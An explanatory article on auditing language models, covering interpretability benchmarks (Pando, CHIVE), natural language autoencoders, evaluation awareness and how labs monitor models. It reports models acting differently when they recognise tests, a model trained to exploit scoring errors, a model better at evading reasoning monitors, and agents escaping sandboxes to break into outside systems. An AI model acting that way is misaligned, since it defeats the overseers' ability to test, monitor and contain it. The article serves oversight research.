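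- **No explanation:** the model learns only to answer yes or no.

For each model, an agent saw ten random inputs with the model's answers. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that seemed to fit them, and GPT-4.1 applied this rule to 90 other inputs. Some agents received nothing else. Others also received either the model's explanations or one white-box tool's report on the same ten inputs. The researchers obtained the explanations by prefilling the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because".

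Giving every agent the same inputs makes the comparison fairer than in AuditBench. In a blog post about *Pando*, one of the researchers points out that AuditBench gave Petri a large budget for conversations but ran its sparse autoencoder on a fixed set of 50 prompts.

The table shows how many of the new answers the agents predicted correctly. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
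|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's explanations were faithful, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When explanations were absent or misleading, the two gradient-based tools added about three to five percentage points. The other white-box tools never improved on the ten examples alone by more than half a percentage point.

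RelP helped the agent identify the right fields more than it helped it predict answers. For four-field rules without explanations, RelP raised the agent's score for naming the fields from 34 to 57 out of 100, but raised its prediction accuracy only from 57% to 61%. The agent can know that risk matters without knowing that the cut-off is 70, and a four-field rule has 15 decision points.

Part of RelP's advantage might also be available without looking inside the model. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that generated decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote. It scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with misleading ones, nearly the same as RelP in the misleading condition. However, the program relied on the fact that the hidden rule was a decision tree, which a real auditor would not know. RelP helped most when examples were scarce. With three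 examples instead of ten, it scored about ten points higher than the agent that had only the examples when explanations were absent or misleading.

The researchers also had an AI agent try to improve on these methods. After 78 experiments over about 25 hours, it had gained only one or two points over RelP.

### A limit on what internals can add

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much any white-box report can improve predictions. Let *D* be the examples with their answers, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's report, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which also sees *X*. Then

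0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ × *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

The term *I*, called conditional mutual information, measures how much the report reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the explanation states the whole rule, no uncertainty remains, so *I* is zero and the report cannot improve on the best prediction. For the report to add five points, *I* must be at least 0.005, on a scale where learning the result of a fair coin toss is 0.693.

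The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the more likely answer. The report can therefore help only by changing the probability of "yes", and a standard inequality limits the average change based on how much information the report contains. This limit can be higher than the real gain. If the answer were a coin toss and the report revealed it, the gain would be 50 percentage points, but the limit would be 59.

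Real predictors often miss information they already have, so a tool might help them by presenting that information more clearly. It might also distract them, as some tools did in AuditBench. The *Pando* experiment gave agents either the model's explanations or a tool's report, but not both, so its results for faithful explanations do not show what a tool would add to them.

### Which field is present and which field decides

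Plain gradients measure how sensitive the gap between the model's "yes" and "no" scores is to each input word. Zhong and colleagues added up the results for the words in each field. RelP is similar but replaces the gradient with a more reliable substitute.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) presents a shortcut for activation patching, an experiment inside the network. For example, the unfinished text "Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". If the second sentence starts with "Anna" instead, the text should continue with "Ben". The investigator runs the model on the original text but overwrites one component's activations with those from the changed version. If the model's preference shifts towards "Ben", that component matters. This test is direct, but it needs a separate run for every component.

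An older shortcut, attribution patching, estimates the effect of each replacement as

(*a*₂ − *a*₁) × *g*,

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the component's activations for the two texts and *g* is the gradient of the output score. The estimate can be badly wrong because a slope describes small changes, while swapping activations can be a large one. RelP replaces *g* with a coefficient ρ. To calculate ρ, it passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs according to their contributions. The rules for this step hold certain parts of the calculation constant, which reduces noise. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of real patching, compared with 0.006 for the older shortcut. For the *Pando* models, Zhong and colleagues used RelP's backward pass to score the words of each input.

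To find out why other tools did worse, Zhong and colleagues examined 80 models that decide whether to buy a car. Each tool gave scores to five fields, such as brand and colour. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field was being scored, and how much more they could explain by knowing whether the model's rule used that field.

| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
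|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 56% |
| Plain gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, favouring rare features | 33% | 0.2% |

Suppose one model's decisions depend on brand and another's on price, and both receive an advertisement for a BMW. Both probably represent "BMW" in their activations because it is in the text. A tool that lists what the activations represent will report "BMW" for both models, although it affects only the first model's decision. Gradients are computed backwards from the decision, so they are more likely to show this difference.

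However, using gradients was not enough on its own. When the researchers used them to select features from a sparse autoencoder, the resulting scores contained almost no information about the rule. The blog post about *Pando* says one possible reason for the weak results from sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing is that the researchers had not adapted these tools to the retrained models, partly because of the cost.

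### Testing a cause by changing one thing

The failures in *Would this change your answer?* arose naturally. Its program, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users. An investigator agent looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt to test possible causes, and collects 30 new responses after each edit.

One prompt was a request for Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight Google model, to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than its first parameter and adds the second, so the values 10 and 2 produce numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else in the code, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30.

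A black-box study of slices could have noticed that Gemma makes more mistakes on functions whose parameters are called "max" and "min". But those functions may also be longer than others or use different formulas, and any of these differences could explain the error gap. The edit compares the script with an altered copy of itself:

- Slice comparison: P(error | names are max and min) − P(error | other names)
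- Counterfactual edit: P(error | this script) − P(error | this script with a and b)

The edit's effect was 26/30 − 1/30, or about 83 percentage points. Only the names had changed, and chance is very unlikely to produce so large a difference, so the names must have affected the answer.

One edit may still leave the cause unclear. Renaming "max" both changes the word and removes a hint about what the parameter does, so the investigator tried other names. "Upper" and "lower" also caused the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" prevented it. The problem was therefore names that suggest a range.

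Edits can also change more than intended, particularly in long prompts. The researchers dropped about 10% of their test cases for this reason. An edit to one script also doesn't show how often Gemma makes the mistake in other code. A developer could measure that on a slice of similar functions, then repeat the edit on several of them to see whether the cause is the same.

### Could tools predict the effect of an edit?

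The researchers turned these investigations into a prediction test. Each question described an edit and asked whether it would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the correct answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Edits with little effect were still plausible causes, because the investigator had considered them worth testing.

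A language model read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the edit would matter. It could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 questions about Gemma. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
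|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's score much worse. The tools did not help with a smaller target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Neither allowing more tool calls nor having an AI agent spend a night improving the instructions made a difference.

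The tools did affect the predictions. When given descriptions from the natural language autoencoder, Opus more often predicted that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

The descriptions often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never linked them. In a sample of 479 questions where the edit affected the behaviour, the descriptions Opus selected stated the causal link for only three.

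In one earlier run, Gemma had to look up the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site. The user had named no channel, so Gemma used "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. Opus had estimated a 56% chance that changing the default would matter. It lowered this to 32% because the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and "xqc" is one, but changing the default did eliminate the behaviour.

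In another case the descriptions helped Opus. Gemma had explained a fragment of code incorrectly, and the descriptions contained its stock explanation but nothing about the surrounding code. From this, Opus correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the fragment alone.

The researchers also trained models on the results of past edits. After training on about 37,000 questions about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus did from the conversation alone. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same kind of data about Qwen, did just as well, so the improvement seems to come from learning how Qwen behaves rather than from Qwen having special access to its own internals.

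### Can a description identify an activation without explaining it?

Natural language autoencoders produce the most readable output of the three tools, so their failure in this test is surprising. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained the model that writes the descriptions (the verbalizer) and the reconstructor to reduce the average of

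‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²,

where *z* is the description of an activation *h* and R(*z*) is the reconstructed activation. The verbalizer and reconstructor start as copies of the model under study. They first learn from summaries written by Claude, because without this step the descriptions were nonsense. For three Claude models, the descriptions preserved enough information to recover 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

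That formula doesn't require the text to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows that the text identifies the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a similar distinction on one released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to judge descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the right description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim, it ranked the original higher 60.2% of the time. That test had 35 cases, so the result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

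Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that descriptions of a model's activations can be useful but inaccurate. For four released autoencoders, 76–93% of the claims in the descriptions contradicted the original text or had no support in it. Yet a language model that saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. When the researchers trained their own autoencoders, the descriptions became both more informative and less accurate. Some unsupported claims might reflect what the model expected to come next, but a reader can't easily tell which ones.

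Changing a model's activations is a stronger check. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the autoencoder's description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The new rhyme ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the model's plan influenced the next line, although the failed attempts suggest that the description did not capture the whole plan.

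Natural language autoencoders also helped in an audit of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit scoring errors. Agents using them found the model's underlying aim without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. For example, when the model added chocolate to a recipe, the natural language autoencoders described this as a known bias of scoring programs, an idea that stood out because it appeared nowhere in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that natural failures are harder to diagnose because their causes are often ordinary parts of the prompt, such as a parameter's name.

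Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to generate hypotheses and then checking them by other means. But an ordinary language model may suggest the same hypotheses. The CHIVE researchers described four behaviours from the Fraser-Taliente paper to two older versions of Claude Opus without mentioning the causes. For every behaviour, each version named the right cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

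Better training may not be enough to make these autoencoders show what caused a model's answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested whether their descriptions showed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then put the mark beside a wrong option in the last question. To check whether the mark had caused a mistake, they removed it and saw whether the answer changed. Improvements to the autoencoder raised most of its other scores but not its score on this test, possibly because activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

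### How far the results apply

Both experiments used fairly small models. Those in *Pando* had about two billion weights, and those in CHIVE's main tool comparisons had 8 billion and 27 billion. Larger models may represent their reasons more clearly, or rely on calculations that are harder to trace.

The planted rules in *Pando* are also very simple. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in such an easy setting are unlikely to succeed on real problems. This is plausible, but a tool designed for ordinary models might fail on artificially trained ones. Wang and colleagues found that a model's results on checks for training damage predicted how well an interpretability tool revealed its planted behaviour. But when Zhong and colleagues added general-purpose text to the training data, it did not help. Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method had a large effect, which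 is another reason not to rely on a single collection of models with planted behaviour.

RelP may succeed more easily in *Pando* than elsewhere, because each field corresponds to particular words and so adding up scores word by word works well. A real model might respond to a user's tone, which is spread across a whole message. For this reason, the researcher who wrote the blog post trusts the negative results more than the positive ones.

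CHIVE partly answers the objection about planted rules because it uses natural failures, and sparse autoencoders did not help with those either. But it did not test RelP or plain gradients, so the two experiments don't show whether the best tools in *Pando* would help with natural failures.

CHIVE also barred tools from changing the prompt or the activations. The ban is reasonable, since a predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment instead of predicting its result, but it excludes activation patching and steering, which are among the main reasons to want white-box access. There is some evidence that finding causes inside a model helps with prediction. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicted whether models would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input. Internal features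 with a causal role in the model's behaviour gave better predictions than features chosen without regard to cause. This task differs from predicting the effect of an edit, but the result is evidence against a general conclusion that internals cannot help.

The way both experiments define a correct answer may also favour black-box methods. Both score predictions against the model's outputs, which is fair if the aim is to predict outputs. However, CHIVE includes only behaviours that an investigator had already explained by editing prompts. Anyone who can run the model can check such an explanation directly, for about $1.90 per investigation.

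White-box tools would be more valuable where no edit can settle the question. For example, a model might agree with a user's false claim because it is confused or because it is sycophantic, and its replies could be the same in both cases. CHIVE presents its test as a stand-in for such cases. Failing the test counts against the three tools, but a tool that is poor at predicting the effects of edits could still detect that a model represented a claim as false.

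## Release testing: when a model can tell it is being tested

An error rate on a test slice predicts failures in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. This is a reasonable assumption for a bird classifier, which processes a photograph of empty sky identically whether a tester or a customer submits it. It is less safe for a language model, because a prompt can contain clues that it is a test, such as an invented company or a suspiciously easy chance to steal a password. Recent models' training data also probably includes a good deal of writing about AI testing.

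Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The term means only that something in the model's activations or output distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and doesn't imply consciousness. A model that recognises a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise carry out, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

### How recognition distorts an error rate

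Suppose a model misbehaves at rate *a* when it recognises a test and at rate *b* when it doesn't, and that it recognises a share *r* of the tests. The measured rate is then

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 tests:

| Tests | Number | Cases of misbehaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised, and the model mentions it | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Recognised silently | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
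| Not recognised | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| All | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |

If the model rarely mistakes a real request for a test, its rate in use will be close to 5%, more than three times the measured rate. Running 100,000 tests of the same kind would only make the 1.4% estimate more precise. Corrections for multiple testing don't help either, because they address random error and this error is systematic.

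A tester could define a slice by recognition, counting only the tests that the model did not recognise. Someone who sees only the output can exclude the 400 tests in which the model mentions a test. The other 600 contain 12 cases of misbehaviour, a rate of 2%, which is still much too low because the model silently recognised 400 of those 600 tests. A reliable reading of the activations would let the tester exclude these as well and find a rate of 5%.

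Even this comparison could mislead, because the tests that a model recognises are probably the crude ones with the most blatant temptations, and so differ from the other tests in more than being recognised. A stronger experiment keeps the prompt the same and changes only whether the model recognises it as a test.

### What developers have found in their own models

Anthropic tried something close to this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model did well on tests for misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend), but it often said that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers used steering vectors to suppress the activations associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind presented the work as an influential case study in his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, partly because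 such a simple method had worked.

The result suggests that recognising the test caused some of the good behaviour. But steering can have side effects, as it did in AuditBench. One safeguard is to add random vectors of the same length and check that they don't increase misbehaviour as much as the steering vector does.

Anthropic found silent recognition in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, during its pre-release audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to turn the model's activations into text. Some descriptions indicated that the model took its situation to be a test, although it had not said so. These tools often produce inaccurate descriptions, but the researchers corroborated their case studies by other means, such as varying the prompt. Case studies can show that silent recognition happens, but not how often.

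Evaluation awareness also limits what OpenAI's alignment tests show about how a model's behaviour generalises, as the company acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report it published about that model. The card includes alignment tests by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo saw evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when GPT-6 Astra used high reasoning effort. If Apollo relied on what the model wrote, the true share would be higher if the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

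OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers that model's successor. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

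In the invented example, that could happen if recognition rose from 80% to 90% of tests and the measured rate stayed at 1.4%, because the rate on unrecognised tests would then have to be 9.5% instead of 5%. The published headlines don't give these rates for GPT-6.2 Astra. If recognition has little effect on its behaviour, similar scores could mean that little has changed. Mowshowitz also thinks it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course, but this forecast is based on two releases.

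### Internal and stated recognition in open models

Outsiders can study evaluation awareness directly in models whose weights are public. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compared what 11 such models said about tests with what could be read from their activations. The models came from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families and had 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights.

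The material was 400 items from an existing benchmark, half set in tests and half in ordinary use. For the black-box measurement, Manek asked each model which kind of item it was reading. The white-box measurement used a probe, a simple calculation that looks for one kind of information in the activations:

1. Take 203 separate pairs of prompts and answers, one of each pair labelled as a test and the other as ordinary use.
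2. At each layer, subtract the average activations for one label from those for the other. The result is a direction that should separate tests from use.
3. For each of the 400 items, calculate how far the activations point in that direction, averaged over the words in the item.
4. Measure how well these scores separate the two kinds of item, and report the layer that does best.

The table shows six of the models. Manek reports the probe's AUC, which isn't directly comparable with the accuracy of the models' answers. The third column therefore gives the accuracy the probe would reach with the best cut-off, calculated from the AUC by assuming that the scores for each kind of item follow bell curves of equal width.

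| Model | Probe, AUC | Probe, approximate accuracy | Model's own answers, accuracy | Position of the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 72% | 47.5% | 97.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 69% | 61.5% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 69% | 77.0% | 88.5% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 61% | 61.0% | 97.6% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 56% | 50.7% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 79% | 50.8% | 37.5% |

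Manek's conclusion that the internal signal is consistently stronger than the models' own answers holds for only some of the models. The probe was more accurate for Qwen 3B, whose answers were no better than guesses. But Gemma 9B's answers were almost as accurate as the probe, and Gemma 2B's were more accurate. The probe's lead was largest for Llama 1B, but that model gave a usable answer for only 60% of the items, so it may have been bad at following the instructions.

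The probe also had an advantage, because Manek used the same 400 items to choose the best of several dozen layers and to score the probe. Choosing the layer this way inflates the score, just as picking the worst of 40 slices inflates an error gap.

The position of the best layer raises a further doubt. Qwen 14B has 48 layers, so a position of 2.1% means the first layer. The probe reads each layer's input, and at the first layer's input the network has not yet combined information from different words. The average can therefore depend only on which words an item contains, so a good score there shows that the two kinds of item use different vocabulary, not that the model has recognised a test. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and from an earlier stage, but warns that a probe shows only that the information is available. Changing the activations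 and watching the behaviour, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would better test whether the model uses it.

Evaluation awareness also did not increase steadily with model size. In the Gemma family, both measures fell as the models grew. All 11 models are far less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra, so these results are weak evidence about the newest systems.

### What each level of access permits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, before most of these findings, that auditors who can only send queries cannot audit a model rigorously. They also describe two kinds of access beyond the black-, grey- and white-box levels introduced earlier. With "de facto white-box" access, auditors can run any calculation on the model through a controlled interface but cannot copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

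| Access | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test sets; search for harmful prompts by hand or by automated trial and error; reuse prompts that worked on other models |
| Grey-box | Also use partial internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words, to guide the search |
| De facto white-box | Also search with gradients, alter activations, study the model's mechanisms and train it further |
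| White-box | Also copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Examine the code, training data, methods and the developer's own test results |

Outside-the-box access is independent of the other levels. An auditor who can only send queries might still see the training data, which would help them choose what to ask.

Auditors can't try every input, and Casper and colleagues point out that queries also don't let them study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter placed in front of it. The difference matters if someone later steals the model or gets around the filter.

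Black-box results also depend heavily on the inputs the auditor chooses. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Evaluation awareness can also change the answers and leave the problem in place, even if nobody intends it.

Gradients show which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to a harmful answer, so an auditor who can use them can search for harmful prompts more efficiently. The auditor can then be more confident in a model that withstands the search than if it had been tested only by guesswork. Further training can also bring out harmful abilities that the model has but doesn't show.

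Casper and colleagues also expected interpretability tools to help auditors diagnose problems, but later evidence is mixed, and neither AuditBench nor CHIVE found an average benefit. Those results count only against particular ways of reading activations. White-box access also allows gradient-based searches and further training, which produce outputs that anyone can judge. The argument for white-box access is therefore stronger than the argument for relying on interpretations of a model's internals.

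### The case for testing from outside

Outsiders can often do black-box audits without the developer's permission, an advantage no white-box tool can match. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the error rates in *Gender Shades* without the companies having to open their systems. An auditor who needs the weights must usually negotiate with the company, which can refuse or limit what the auditor may examine and publish. Black-box auditors also need the company's permission if it has not yet released the model.

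The results are also easier to check. A second auditor can send the same prompts and count the failures, if the company hasn't changed the model. A claim that certain activations represent awareness of a test requires the reader to trust an interpretation, and Manek's results show how easily a probe can pick up something simpler.

Companies have used related arguments to resist deeper access. Casper and colleagues cite Google's 2021 lobbying on the EU's AI Act, in which it said that input/output auditing and other methods would always be better than direct access to source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim also addresses only source code, while most of what a neural network does depends on its weights.

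Security is a more serious objection. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Casper and colleagues propose controlled interfaces, secure rooms for auditors and legal agreements like those used for audits in other industries. These would reduce the risk of a leak, but someone must build and staff them, and the auditor would still depend on the company's cooperation.

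An investigation at OpenAI in 2026 shows how limited access can be even with that cooperation. In July, AI agents running a cybersecurity test there had escaped their isolated environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days on site. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. The published reports give no sign that anyone examined the model's activations.

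The investigators therefore had less than black-box access to that model, even though they were inside the company. They could study what the agents had written and done, but they could not test an explanation with a counterfactual edit, because that requires a working copy of the model, though not access to its internals.

### How laboratories now use internals

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Google DeepMind announced its change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to work aimed directly at safety problems. The team now chooses problems where interpretability has an advantage over other methods, and measures progress on tasks whose results it can check. It thinks interpretability is good at suggesting what drives a behaviour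 but weak at explaining it completely or precisely. For example, if a model wrote insecure code, the team would rather gather evidence on whether it was scheming or confused than try to prove a model safe.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that black-box monitoring, which relies on a model's output and written reasoning, may be getting worse. It can miss reasoning the model doesn't write down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

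Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models have behaved badly, including attacks on real computer systems. Lindsey argues that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which parts of its situation influenced it. Counterfactual edits, like those in CHIVE, can address which parts of the situation mattered without inspecting the model's internals, so white-box tools should be most useful for learning what the model was "thinking".

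Tools that turn activations into text have become central to this work. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's production monitors are now based on such tools, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Errors in their descriptions matter less in monitoring than in explanation, because somebody can investigate an alert before acting on it. A description that omits a harmful plan is more dangerous than a false alarm, because it raises no alert to investigate.

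OpenAI uses a simpler white-box method, activation probes, as the first layer of its internal monitoring, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). A probe needs little extra compute because it reuses activations that the model produces anyway.

A probe works better as a first check than as a final one. Suppose that 100 of a million actions by AI agents are harmful, and that a probe flags 95% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 95 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 will be correct. A slower, more careful check can then examine about 10,100 actions instead of a million, but it will not cover the five harmful actions that the probe missed unless something else reveals them.

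Production monitoring avoids part of the problem with release tests because it observes the model in real use. But developers must first design the monitor and measure how much misbehaviour it misses, often using staged examples. If the model recognises those examples as tests, a probe trained on them may learn to detect that recognition instead of the misbehaviour, and then fail in real use.

### What a company's report can show

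Companies decide which of these results to publish. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He was arguing for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies.

Such reports are most believable when they contain bad news. OpenAI had little to gain by reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more evaluation awareness than its predecessor, so the finding is probably real. When a report doesn't mention a particular problem, that is much weaker evidence that the problem is absent, because the company may not have looked for it, may have used tests that the model recognised, or may have left the result out.

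Comparisons between versions are useful if the company ran the same tests on both, although a change in evaluation awareness can still make them misleading. The company has less control over findings from outside testers such as Apollo Research, but readers still need to know what access the testers had and whether they could publish freely. For this reason, Casper and colleagues ask for transparency about access and methods.

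Outsiders can try prompts similar to the company's on a released model, but they usually can't test earlier versions or the model without its filters. For a closed model, they also can't repeat measurements of activations. A useful report would therefore state how many tests the model recognised, how the researchers detected this, and how much its behaviour changed when they suppressed the recognition. Small details can matter. Because Manek published the position of each probe's best layer, readers can work out that the signal in Qwen 14B came from vocabulary alone. Without similar detail, nobody outside the company could spot the same mistake in a report on a closed model.
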